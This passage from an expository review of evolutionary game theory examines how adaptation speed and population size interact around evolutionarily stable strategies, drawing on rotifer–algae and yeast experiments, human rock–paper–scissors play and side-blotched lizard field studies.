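Masuda also simulated 200 players whose adaptation rates were spread evenly around a fixed average. When all the rates were equal, the oscillations grew until one strategy took over. When rates ranged from 60% to 140% of the average, all three strategies survived much longer, and with a range from 20% to 180% the oscillations were also smaller. The theory predicts that the oscillations should die out, but they never did so completely. This may be due to chance, or to the fact that players copied only those who were doing better,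 which differs from the exact conditions of the proof.

When a loss lowers a player's payoff slightly more than a win raises it, a population with a single adaptation rate moves away from the equal mixture. The three strategies usually coexisted with the wider range of rates, from 20% to 180% of the average, but the narrower range did not prevent collapse. Masuda found similar damping in a public-goods game in which players could contribute, free-ride or stay out.

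Mixed rates did not stabilise every cyclic game. Masuda tried several versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a model of cooperation based on reputation, with 200 to 1,000 players, but the oscillations continued at every value tested. Masuda suspects that during each cycle of these games one strategy becomes so rare that chance can eliminate it. Different adaptation rates would not help, because they do not move the equilibrium away from the edge. Constable and McKane regard such uncertainty as a general difficulty with simulations of individuals, because when a model has many rules, it may be unclear which of them produced the outcome.

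## Laboratory experiments on adaptation and population size

Microbes and other tiny organisms can go through dozens of generations in a few weeks, so experimenters can watch strategies and population size change together. They can also study one process without the other. A culture grown from a single cell can change in size, but it has almost no inherited variation and cannot adapt until a useful mutation appears. In a game among a fixed group of people, players can change strategies while the population size stays constant because there are no births or deaths.

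### Rotifers and algae

Rotifers are microscopic animals that filter algae out of water. Researchers at Cornell University grew them with the green alga *Chlorella vulgaris* in chemostats, which supply nutrients and remove cells at a steady rate. Yoshida, Ellner and colleagues (2007), in *Cryptic Population Dynamics*, used 380-millilitre vessels in which nitrate was the scarce nutrient, and counted the rotifers and algae every day. At the outflow rates used, an uneaten cell stayed in the vessel for an average of 1.0 to 1.25 days.

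Some *Chlorella* cells pass through a rotifer's gut alive, but these defended cells grow more slowly than vulnerable ones when nitrate is scarce. The algae and rotifers both reproduce asexually in the chemostat, so the algae adapt when one clone (the descendants of a single cell) outgrows another.

The group had earlier compared algae with and without inherited variation. In one treatment, all the algae descended from a single cell, and the researchers added rotifers early so that mutants had little time to spread. Both populations went through short cycles, with rotifers peaking a quarter of a cycle after the algae, as in standard predator–prey models. In the other treatment, with algae from several sources, the cycles were longer and rotifers were most numerous when algae were scarcest. *Effects of rapid prey evolution on predator-prey cycles* models these cultures, with short cycles of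 6 to 12 days and long ones of 20 to 40. Further tests gave evidence against other explanations, such as changes in the algae's quality as food or in the survival of rotifer eggs.

In two later runs, the rotifers cycled while the algae stayed almost constant. In one of these, which lasted about 100 days, the researchers started with several algal clones and added rotifers on day 12. Three ordinary short cycles followed. Around day 50, with no change in conditions, the algae fell to a low and nearly constant level, while the rotifers kept cycling with a period of about 16.5 days instead of 12. An observer who saw only these counts would conclude that the two species did not interact.

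Yoshida and colleagues interpret these runs as the cryptic cycles described earlier, in which changes in the numbers of defended and vulnerable clones offset each other. Their model produces such cycles if defence is effective and otherwise reduces fitness only slightly. But they did not count the clones separately in these two runs, so they inferred the change in composition.

Experimenters started 30-millilitre chemostats with susceptible *E. coli* bacteria and T4, a virus that kills them. After about 75 hours they added a resistant strain with a harmless genetic marker, which let them count the two strains separately. Total bacterial numbers then stopped cycling, within the accuracy of the counts, but virus numbers still varied over as much as five orders of magnitude, and the susceptible share of the bacteria varied too. In one run the susceptible strain became common for a time, and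 the resistant strain declined by almost the same amount. In another run the susceptible strain stayed too rare for this comparison.

None of these results tests an ESS calculated beforehand. The researchers compared the algae with a model, whose cost of defence they estimated by fitting the model to rotifer and algal counts from two earlier experiments. The model does imply an ESS if the nitrate level and the total numbers of algae and rotifers stay fixed. Rotifers filter less water when digestible food is plentiful, so a vulnerable cell is safer among other vulnerable cells. With a billion algae per litre and a completely inedible defended clone, the model gives a vulnerable cell a 46% lower risk of being eaten when 90% of the algae are vulnerable than when 10% are. Neither clone benefits from being rare, so no mixture can be an ESS. An all-defended population is the ESS when rotifers are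 common, an all-vulnerable population is the ESS when they are scarce, and both are ESSs at some rotifer numbers in between.

A cycling population lags behind this moving ESS. The defended share of the algae rises as long as there are enough rotifers to make defence worthwhile, so it peaks just as selection begins to favour the vulnerable clone. In the simulations by Yoshida and colleagues, average vulnerability is therefore a quarter of a cycle out of phase with rotifer numbers.

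### Why genetic variation acts like a higher speed ratio

Starting with several clones instead of one speeds up adaptation, because a trait's average changes at a rate equal to its variance times the slope of fitness. A single clone has no variance, so its average does not change. *Rapid prey evolution and the dynamics of two-predator food webs* shows that the rule for the rate of change is exact for two prey clones. The trait is palatability, the chance that a rotifer digests a cell it has swallowed. If the vulnerable clone's share is x, and the defended and vulnerable clones have palatabilities p₁ and p₂, the variance of palatability is x(1 − x)(p₂ − p₁)². When the clones are equally common, the variance is 0.2025 for palatabilities of 0.1 and 1 but 0.0625 for palatabilities of 0.5 and 1, so under the same slope average palatability changes less than a third as fast in the second case.

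In *Genetic variation determines which feedbacks drive and alter predator–prey eco-evolutionary cycles*, Cortez (2018) treats the variance as a separate number that multiplies the slope, so it has the same role as k. In a real culture, the variance changes over time and disappears when one clone takes over.

Becks, Ellner and colleagues (2010), in *Reduction of adaptive genetic diversity radically alters eco-evolutionary community dynamics*, varied the initial range of defences in another alga, *Chlamydomonas*. Populations with a wide range went through long cycles that preserved the variation, while those with a narrow range settled at an equilibrium with only one type of alga.

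In an earlier conference talk on the same system, *Changes in genetic variance can radically alter eco-evolutionary dynamics*, Hairston, Becks and colleagues (2009) describe how they prepared the algae. They grew some for many generations with rotifers and others without. The algae grown without rotifers remained single cells, while those grown with rotifers formed clumps, some of more than a hundred cells, which are harder to eat. They then started replicate chemostats with one culture or the other. As the group's model had predicted, the populations cycled if the best-defended algae were very hard to eat and stabilized if these algae were only moderately defended.

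More variation thus kept the algae from settling at an equilibrium, but the experiment changed more than the speed of adaptation. A better defence also changes the payoffs, and the two treatments had different equilibria, one of them with a single type. A test that isolates the effect of k would keep the equilibrium the same and change only how fast the population moves around it.

More variation does not always have this effect. *The stabilizing effects of genetic diversity on predator-prey dynamics* describes an experiment with the same rotifer and an alga, *Synura petersenii*, that can live as single cells or in colonies. Greater initial diversity made total prey numbers vary less. Cortez points out that defence evolved in both the low- and high-variation treatments of both experiments, so the treatments differed in the amount of variation, not in whether the prey evolved. Either result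 is possible under the stability test, depending on which of the two self-effects is positive. But a steadier total is weak evidence that the mix of prey types has settled, since the total is also steady in cryptic cycles.

Adaptation can affect population size within days. In *Change in prey genotype frequency rescues predator from extinction* (2022), rotifers fed on *Chlamydomonas* in salty water. Rotifer numbers fell and then recovered when the algae could evolve, but either fell or rose throughout when the algae could not. The recovery followed an increase in undefended algae over the first four or five days, but when each salt level was considered separately, this link was clear at only one.

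### Yeast that share sugar

Population size can also decide which strategy does better. Baker's yeast can live on sucrose by making invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into simpler sugars. About 99% of these sugars drift away to other cells, so a cell that makes invertase mostly feeds its neighbours. In *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics Determines the Fate of Social Microbial Populations*, Sanchez and Gore (2013) grew these invertase-making "cooperators" together with "cheaters", a strain without the invertase gene.

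Each culture held 200 microlitres. After the cells had grown for 23.5 hours, the researchers measured their density and the share of cooperators, then moved one part in 667 to fresh medium. To make up for this dilution, a population has to double 9.4 times a day. When cooperators are sparse, free sugar is scarce, and the 1% that they keep lets them outgrow the cheaters. When cooperators are dense, sugar is plentiful for everyone, and cheaters grow faster because they are not slowed by making the enzyme.

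Sanchez and Gore started 60 cultures with different densities and shares of cooperators, and followed them for five days, or about 50 generations. Density and the share of cooperators seemed to change erratically when plotted separately, but plotting them against each other revealed a boundary between the cultures that survived and those that died out. The survivors spiralled towards a joint equilibrium with 8.6 ± 0.7% cooperators and 57,800 ± 2,100 cells per microlitre (standard errors from three cultures). Another 60 cultures, which started near this point, spiralled in the same way over eight days.

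The spirals are evidence that the two rates were comparable, because deviations in the two-variable stability test spiral only if (ka − d)² is smaller than −4kbc. When k is very large or very small, (ka − d)² is larger than −4kbc, and the population approaches its equilibrium without circling it.

On the other side of the boundary, cooperators also became more common because selection favours them at low density, so the populations were moving towards the ESS for their size. But dilution removed cells faster than they multiplied, and the cultures died out before they reached that ESS or had enough cooperators to survive.

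At any fixed density, cheaters gain as cooperators spread, so the stable mixture is an ESS. In Sanchez and Gore's model, the advantage passes from cooperators to cheaters above a certain density of cooperators, so doubling the total density halves the share of cooperators at the ESS. In the real cultures, density rises 667-fold every day. At the joint equilibrium, a culture starts the day with about 7 cooperators per microlitre and ends it with about 5,000. Cooperators gain share early in the day and lose it later, and at equilibrium these changes cancel.

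Theory had independently predicted that such a mixture, an ESS, would exist. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* describes earlier competitions between these yeast strains, most of which ended in coexistence, as expected for a Snowdrift game. Earlier studies had restarted every growth cycle at the same density, so population size could not respond to the mix. Sanchez and Gore's model also predicted the boundary and the spirals before they ran the set of 60 cultures. However, they read the ESS's location, 8.6%, off the cultures themselves, so it was not an independent prediction. They had measured growth at different densities in a separate experiment, but its conditions were too different from those of the main experiment for those measurements to apply.

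*Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* takes the opposite approach, controlling density in another yeast to isolate the effect of how often cells meet. The experimenters found that whether the two types can coexist depends on density. This design can locate the ESS at each population size, but it cannot show whether a population would reach that ESS if its size were free to change.

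### Yeast in worsening conditions

Populations of cooperators alone reached a final size of 59,600 cells per microlitre, and populations that also contained cheaters were only about 3% smaller. But the mixed populations had only a twelfth as many cooperators, which put them much closer to the boundary between survival and extinction. Sanchez and Gore diluted six pure and six mixed populations 32,000-fold on a single day, then returned to the usual 667-fold dilution. All six pure populations recovered, while all six mixed ones died out. In tests with ten sizes of shock, mixed populations could withstand shocks only about a fifth as large as those pure populations could.

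They then made conditions permanently worse by raising the daily dilution from 667-fold to 1,739-fold, so a population needed 10.8 doublings a day to hold its size instead of 9.4.

| Change in daily dilution | Pure cooperators surviving | Mixed populations surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 667 to 1,739 in one step | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| 667 to 1,333, then to 1,739 ten days later | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

All the populations also survived when the researchers raised the dilution gradually. Each treatment had only six cultures, but if the two schedules were equally dangerous for mixed populations, a difference this large would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time.

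In the model, a sudden change moves the boundary past the old equilibrium, putting the population on the side that leads to extinction. After a smaller change, the population is still on the safe side and has time to reach the new equilibrium. Higher dilution leaves fewer cells at the start of each day, which favours cooperators for longer, so their share should rise in the meantime.

Sanchez and Gore varied how fast the environment changed but not how fast the yeast adapted. For a population following a moving equilibrium, the two are closely related. The earlier formula gives the gap as v/r, so halving the equilibrium's speed v shrinks the gap as much as doubling the population's rate of approach r. The formula does not account for extinction, which occurred in this experiment when the gap became too large.

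### People playing rock–paper–scissors

In an experiment with people, researchers can choose the payoffs, so they can calculate the ESS before anyone plays. *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2013) used two main versions of the game. Each entry below gives the row player's payoff, first in the stable version and then in the unstable one.

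| | Against Rock | Against Paper | Against Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 36 / 60 | 24 / 0 | 66 / 66 |
| **Paper** | 96 / 72 | 36 / 60 | 30 / 30 |
| **Scissors** | 24 / 0 | 96 / 72 | 36 / 60 |

Both versions have the same Nash equilibrium, with 25% Rock, 25% Paper and 50% Scissors, and an average payoff of 48. Every pure strategy also earns 48 against this mixture, so the mixture is an ESS only if it meets the second payoff condition, which requires it to earn more against any alternative strategy than that alternative earns against itself. In the stable version, the mixture earns 42 against someone who always plays Scissors, while two such players each earn 36 against each other. The mixture also meets the condition against every other alternative, so it is an ESS. In the unstable version, the mixture earns 54 against a Scissors player, while two Scissors players each earn 60,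 so it is not an ESS.

Eleven groups of eight students each played 25 three-minute periods. Every player earned the payoff of their own choice against the average choice of the group, and a coloured triangle on the screen showed what each possible mixture would earn. In continuous play, players could change their choice at any time. Their actual strategy either changed at once or moved gradually towards the new choice, taking ten seconds to go from one pure strategy to another. In discrete play, everyone chose simultaneously every nine seconds, and the triangle showed payoffs from the previous round. Six groups played each combination of game and timing.

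Continuous play cycled in both versions. The group circled the equilibrium about a dozen times in one slow period of the stable game, and about ten times, in much wider circles, in one slow period of the unstable game. When Cason and colleagues reversed the order in which the strategies beat each other, the cycles also changed direction, as theory predicts.

Cycles were significantly larger in the unstable game than in the stable game under every kind of timing. In continuous play, they usually shrank between the first and last of the five periods that a group played in a row. But even in late periods of the stable game, groups came close to the ESS and stayed about 0.1 away, although the standard theory predicts that they should converge to it. This distance is the straight-line distance between the group's strategy frequencies and those of the ESS. A group with 25% Rock, 32% Paper and 43%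 Scissors is about that far away.

In the slow stable game, play averaged 23.6% Rock, 26.5% Paper and 50.0% Scissors, very near the ESS, even though the group kept circling. In the unstable game, average play was closer to the average of the cycle that best-response theory predicts than to the Nash equilibrium.

Group size was always eight, so population change did not contribute to these cycles, but the speed of adjustment did. Cycles were larger in the treatments where people could make bigger changes before the payoffs they saw reflected those changes. Cason and colleagues show that, if such steps are too large, cycles can persist even around an ESS. They suggest this overshoot, which separate generations also cause in the replicator equation, as a possible reason why the stable game did not settle. Another possibility is that people choose best responses imprecisely. That would fit the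 unstable game, where cycles were smaller than exact best responses would produce, but with imprecision alone, the stable game should still converge.

Cason and colleagues found no consistent direction of rotation in discrete play of the stable game. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) disputes this, reporting significant cycles in all the discrete treatments after correcting two mistakes in the method for counting cycles.

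Small groups make such cycles hard to detect. If eight people each picked one pure strategy at random with the ESS probabilities, their combined frequencies would typically be about 0.28 from the ESS, nearly three times the distance seen in continuous play. Cason and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Hoffman, Suetens, Nowak and Gneezy, in which 30 groups of eight played 100 rounds each. A loss cost 1, and a win earned 0.1, 1 or 3. The equal mixture was an ESS only when a win earned 3. The groups' distance from the mixture was about what random choice would produce when a win earned 1 or 3, and larger when it earned 0.1, so it did not distinguish the game with an ESS from the borderline game without one, where a win earned 1.

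## Field measurements of the two rates

Field biologists can count and measure animals year after year and compare how fast the counts and the measurements change. Outside the laboratory, they cannot set the speed ratio k or hold a population's size constant.

### Trait change and population change on one scale

Herd size is counted in animals and horn length is measured in centimetres, so comparing how fast they change requires removing the units. In *How fast is fast?*, DeLong, Forbes and colleagues (2016) divide each change by the starting value and by the number of generations it took. If average horn length falls from 60 to 57 centimetres in one generation while the herd grows from 100 to 120, the rates, ignoring their signs, are 0.05 for horn length and 0.20 for herd size, and the ratio of the first to the second is 0.25.

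DeLong and colleagues searched the literature for records of a trait and a population measured over the same period, and found 21 from 17 species. Eleven species lived in the wild, among them cod, cliff swallows, bighorn sheep, one of Darwin's finches and a human population. The other six were algae, rotifers and single-celled animals in laboratories. Most of the traits were body measurements, and none was a behaviour that an individual can change from day to day.

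On average, traits changed a quarter as fast as population size. The standard error of 0.05 implies that the ratio of the two rates had a standard deviation of about 0.23 across records. Hardly any record had a ratio above two thirds, and only one, for the size of cell clumps in laboratory *Chlamydomonas*, came close to 1. Population size changed faster than the trait in more than 82% of the intervals between measurements, but in a few intervals the trait changed many times faster. Traits did not change faster in species whose population sizes changed faster.

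The trait change was mainly genetic in nine species. In six it was mainly plastic, meaning that conditions changed how individuals developed but not their genes. In the other two, the cause was unknown. The two kinds of change did not differ detectably in speed, but DeLong and colleagues calculate that a reliable test would need 38 studies. The classification is also uncertain because genetic and plastic change are often hard to tell apart, as *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* points out.

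The average of a quarter is probably too high for species in general, because biologists who study evolution in progress choose species that evolve quickly. Errors in counting animals lower the average, because they make populations appear to change more than they do.

This ratio is not k. It is zero both for a population at a fixed ESS and for one with no inherited variation. A hard winter that kills animals regardless of strategy lowers the ratio without affecting the strength of selection. A population with a ratio of a quarter may still be keeping up with its ESS. If a 10% rise in population size moves the ESS by 2.5%, a trait that keeps up perfectly will change a quarter as fast as the population.

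Dividing by the starting value also doesn't show how large a change is relative to the variation in the population. A loss of 3 centimetres is very large if horn lengths in the herd have a standard deviation of 3 centimetres, and modest if they have one of 15. Biologists therefore often use the haldane, a change of one standard deviation per generation. Percentage changes in a strategy's share also depend on which strategy one counts. When one of two strategies goes from 30% to 60%, its share doubles, while its rival's falls by only 43%. The logarithm of x/(1 − x) changes by 1.25 whichever strategy one counts. When strategies are inherited, this number is the difference between the two strategies' growth, so it can be compared directly with the change in the logarithm of N.

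### Splitting a change in growth rate

A small change in a trait can have a large effect on a population. Hairston, Ellner and colleagues (2005), in *Rapid evolution and the convergence of ecological and evolutionary time*, therefore measure evolution by its effect. Suppose that a population's growth rate R depends on an average trait z and on a feature of the environment E, such as the food supply. Then

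dR/dt = (∂R/∂z)(dz/dt) + (∂R/∂E)(dE/dt).

The first term is the evolutionary contribution and the second the ecological one. With yearly data, one can estimate both by comparing four growth rates. Here are invented values for a seed-eating bird whose beak became larger in a drought:

| | Last year's seeds | This year's seeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Last year's beaks** | 0.10 | −0.50 |
| **This year's beaks** | 0.05 | −0.20 |

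The growth rate fell from 0.10 to −0.20. The change in seeds lowered it by 0.60 with the old beaks and by 0.25 with the new ones, an average of 0.425. The change in beaks lowered it by 0.05 with the old seeds but raised it by 0.30 with the new ones, an average gain of 0.125. Together, these averages give the observed fall of 0.30. The effect of evolution (the change in beaks) was about 0.3 times the size of the effect of ecology (the change in seeds). Only the top-left and bottom-right entries can be observed, so the other two have to be estimated with a statistical model of how growth depends on beaks and seeds.

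The best-known application is to the medium ground finch, a Galápagos bird that Peter and Rosemary Grant followed for three decades. *The Newest Synthesis* (Schoener, 2011) reproduces part of the record, from the mid-1970s to about 1990, including the number of birds, their body and beak size, the weight of seeds on the ground and the fraction of large seeds. Hairston and colleagues estimated that changes in the birds' traits contributed 2.2 times as much to changes in population growth as ecological changes did, or 69% of the two contributions combined, ignoring their signs. For a freshwater copepod, a small crustacean whose life cycle evolved in response to fish predation, the evolutionary contribution was about a quarter of the ecological one.

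The data of DeLong and colleagues include the same finches, whose beaks changed slowly compared with their numbers. Both results can be right, because a slight change in a beak can decide whether a bird can crack the seeds that remain after a drought. The finch result shows that an inherited trait can alter population growth while the population is changing. It does not give the ESS beak size for a given supply of seeds, or how far the birds were from it.

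The method also counts every change in the trait as evolution. If birds are small because they hatched in a bad year, the evolutionary term includes an effect of the weather. A 2011 conference talk on the method, *Does rapid evolution matter?*, warns that the error can be serious in either direction. It proposes using the Price equation, a general formula for how averages change under selection, to make a three-part split that separates inherited from non-inherited trait change.

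### Two kinds of mother in the side-blotched lizard

The side-blotched lizard (*Uta stansburiana*) is a closer example of a game whose payoffs depend on population size. Barry Sinervo's group began yearly censuses of a population on rock outcrops near Los Banos, California, around 1990. Most live only one breeding season, so a year is roughly a generation.

Females have orange or yellow throats. Orange females lay many small eggs, while yellow females lay fewer, larger ones. A female cannot lay eggs that are both numerous and large. *The Developmental, Physiological, Neural and Genetical Causes and Consequences of Frequency-Dependent Selection* (Sinervo and Calsbeek, 2006) reviews data in which the genetic correlation between a mother's egg size and her daughters' clutch size is −0.92. In the group's experiments, a hormone that stimulates the ovaries made females lay more and smaller eggs,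 and removing some of the developing eggs made the remaining ones larger.

When lizards are scarce, hatchlings have little competition, so orange females leave more surviving offspring because they produce more hatchlings. These offspring fill the habitat within a year. In a crowded habitat, the yellow females' large hatchlings survive better, while many of the small ones die. The population crashes, and lizards are scarce again the next year. Population size and the mix of throat colours therefore both follow a two-year cycle, in which orange females are most common in crowded years and yellow females make up a larger share in sparse ones.

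Payoffs were estimated from six years of field data as the number of offspring that survived to maturity, and each type had an advantage when it was rare. But yellow females were always rare in the crowded years, so the counts alone cannot separate the effect of being rare from the effect of crowding. To separate them, the group released giant hatchlings, from artificially enlarged eggs, onto plots where such hatchlings were either rare or common. The giants survived better only where they were rare. Svensson and Sinervo (2000), in *Experimental excursions on adaptive landscapes*, manipulated density as well as egg size and found that selection on egg size depended on density. Physiological evidence also points to an effect of crowding. Comendant, Sinervo and colleagues, in *Social competition, corticosterone and survival in female lizard morphs*, report that a female's level of a stress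 hormone varied with the density and colours of her neighbours, and that this response differed between the two types.

### Tracking, overshoot or a joint cycle

These lizards are half a cycle behind the ESS for their current numbers, since crowding favours yellow but orange is most common in crowded years. In the earlier formula for a population that continuously follows a moving ESS, the lag never exceeds a quarter of a cycle. The lag is longer here because generations are separate. Selection in a sparse year favours orange, but the orange daughters breed a year later, when the habitat is full.

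A delay of this kind can make colours and numbers cycle together even if neither would cycle alone. Let u be the deviation of the logarithm of orange females per yellow female from its equilibrium value, and v the deviation of the logarithm of population size. With invented coefficients, next year's values are

u′ = u − k(1.4u + 0.8v)

v′ = v − (0.8u + 1.4v).

Crowding lowers the orange share, and a high orange share lowers next year's numbers because so many small hatchlings compete. If numbers stayed fixed and k were 1, a deviation in colour would change sign and shrink to 40% of its size each year. A deviation in numbers would do the same if colours stayed fixed. When both can change, a deviation of 0.10 in each becomes −0.12 the next year and 0.144 the year after, and the swings grow until something outside these equations limits them. If k is below 0.81, the swings die out, so in this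 example slower adaptation would let the population settle at its joint equilibrium.

In real lizards, numbers might instead alternate for some other reason, with v going from 0.10 to −0.10 and back, while the mix of colours only responds. The first equation, at k = 1, then gives a u that alternates between 0.13 and −0.13, again with orange most common in crowded years. The two cycles therefore have the same timing whether females' strategies help cause the crashes or only react to them. Researchers could test this by adding and removing females to keep the mix of colours constant on some plots for several years. If numbers there still alternated, changes in the mix could not be what sustains the cycle.

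Weather is the main rival explanation. In southern Nevada, populations of the same species grew by about 40% between 1966 and 1967 and shrank by about 50% over the next year. *The demography of the lizard, Uta stansburiana Baird and Girard* attributes this to differences in breeding and survival between the years. Most females laid five clutches in 1966 but only two or three in 1967. This shows that a large swing in numbers can be explained without a game between strategies, although one rise and fall does not establish a cycle.

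A short record adds to the difficulty because irregular ups and downs easily resemble a two-year cycle. In a series of unrelated random numbers, two thirds of the values are higher or lower than both of their neighbours, and ten such values alternate perfectly about 3% of the time. The experiments, which support the selection that the explanation requires, are stronger evidence for the lizard cycle than the sequence of counts.

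### Males and a moving ESS

Males of this species play another game. Orange-throated males take over large territories, blue ones guard their mates, and yellow ones sneak onto other males' territories. Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017), in *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, estimated the payoffs from about 25 years of census data on the main population and 14 years on three others. In those three, the researchers had released young with different mixes of colour genes. They fitted a replicator equation with discrete generations and let each payoff vary with the number of males and with summer heat.

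Under average conditions, the estimated ESS has 38% orange, 40% blue and 22% yellow genes. If conditions never changed, even a population that started far from this mixture would reach it, within sampling error, in five to eight years at most. But conditions change, and the estimated ESS moves drastically from one year to the next, often to a mixture that lacks one colour. Friedman and colleagues describe the population as "chasing" an erratic target. This is the most direct field evidence of a population moving towards an ESS, and it indicates that the population does not reach it.

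However, the ESS in this study is not an independent prediction, because Friedman and colleagues inferred the payoffs from the same frequency changes that the payoffs are meant to explain. Their full model fits 25 parameters to only about 65 yearly changes. They acknowledge that population size partly depends on the females' strategies, but they treated it as an external input, so the model does not test whether population size and strategy frequencies cycle together. The four populations began with very different mixes of strategies but came to cycle in step within ten generations, which suggests that shared weather drives part of the change.

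*The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game* (Corl, Guzman and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's biological basis by reporting two gene variants where earlier work had assumed three. All 44 orange males examined had two copies of one variant, while nearly all blue males and most yellow ones had at least one copy of the other. Corl and colleagues propose that males with the second variant become blue guarders if they get a territory and yellow sneakers if they don't. In 14 years of surveys, blue and yellow males rose and fell in frequency together, as this explanation predicts but separate inheritance of the two colors does not.

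Part of the male mix changes through inheritance, over generations, and another part can change within a season, so a single k cannot describe both. In one version of Corl and colleagues' model, the frequencies cycle every six generations, close to the roughly five-year cycle in the field. In the three-variant model, they cycle every 44 generations. Corl and colleagues name climate and density-dependent selection on females as further possible causes. Because they studied males, they leave open how the females' two strategies are inherited.

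### Payoffs that nobody has measured

We can tell whether a wild population is at its ESS or behind it only if we know the payoffs, including those for strategies and population sizes not currently present. Field studies seldom measure these payoffs, and in the male lizards the results depend heavily on the measure used. Counts of offspring sired had suggested that a rare blue male among orange males does worse than they do. Friedman and colleagues' estimates, which also include survival to adulthood, suggest that he does better. The first set of payoffs implies a slow spiral towards the ESS, and the second implies a rapid approach.

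The fact that a mixture of types has lasted a long time cannot replace measurements of their payoffs. European wall lizards also have three throat colours, and the mixture lasted for millions of years. A new, aggressive form is now spreading from the region around Rome, and the Max Planck Society's *‘Hulk’ wall lizards cause millions of years of color diversity to disappear* (2026) reports that yellow and orange throats vanish where it arrives, consistently across 220 populations. The old mixture was not stable against this form, though it may have been stable against every type that had appeared before.

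Even in a well-studied population, a lag behind the ESS looks like arrival at a different ESS. In the Hawk–Dove example with a slowly falling ESS, the share of Hawks stayed about 3 percentage points above the ESS. An observer who finds 53% Hawks where theory predicts 50% could explain the excess just as well by assuming that the prize is worth 6% more than previously thought. If the environment stopped changing, the excess would shrink if it came from a lag, but not if the population was already at its ESS. The random scatter that Friedman and colleagues estimate for their lizards is about 8 percentage points a year for a type that makes up half the population. With that much scatter, it would take about thirty yearly censuses to distinguish a steady 3-point gap from no gap, even if each year's scatter were independent of the last.
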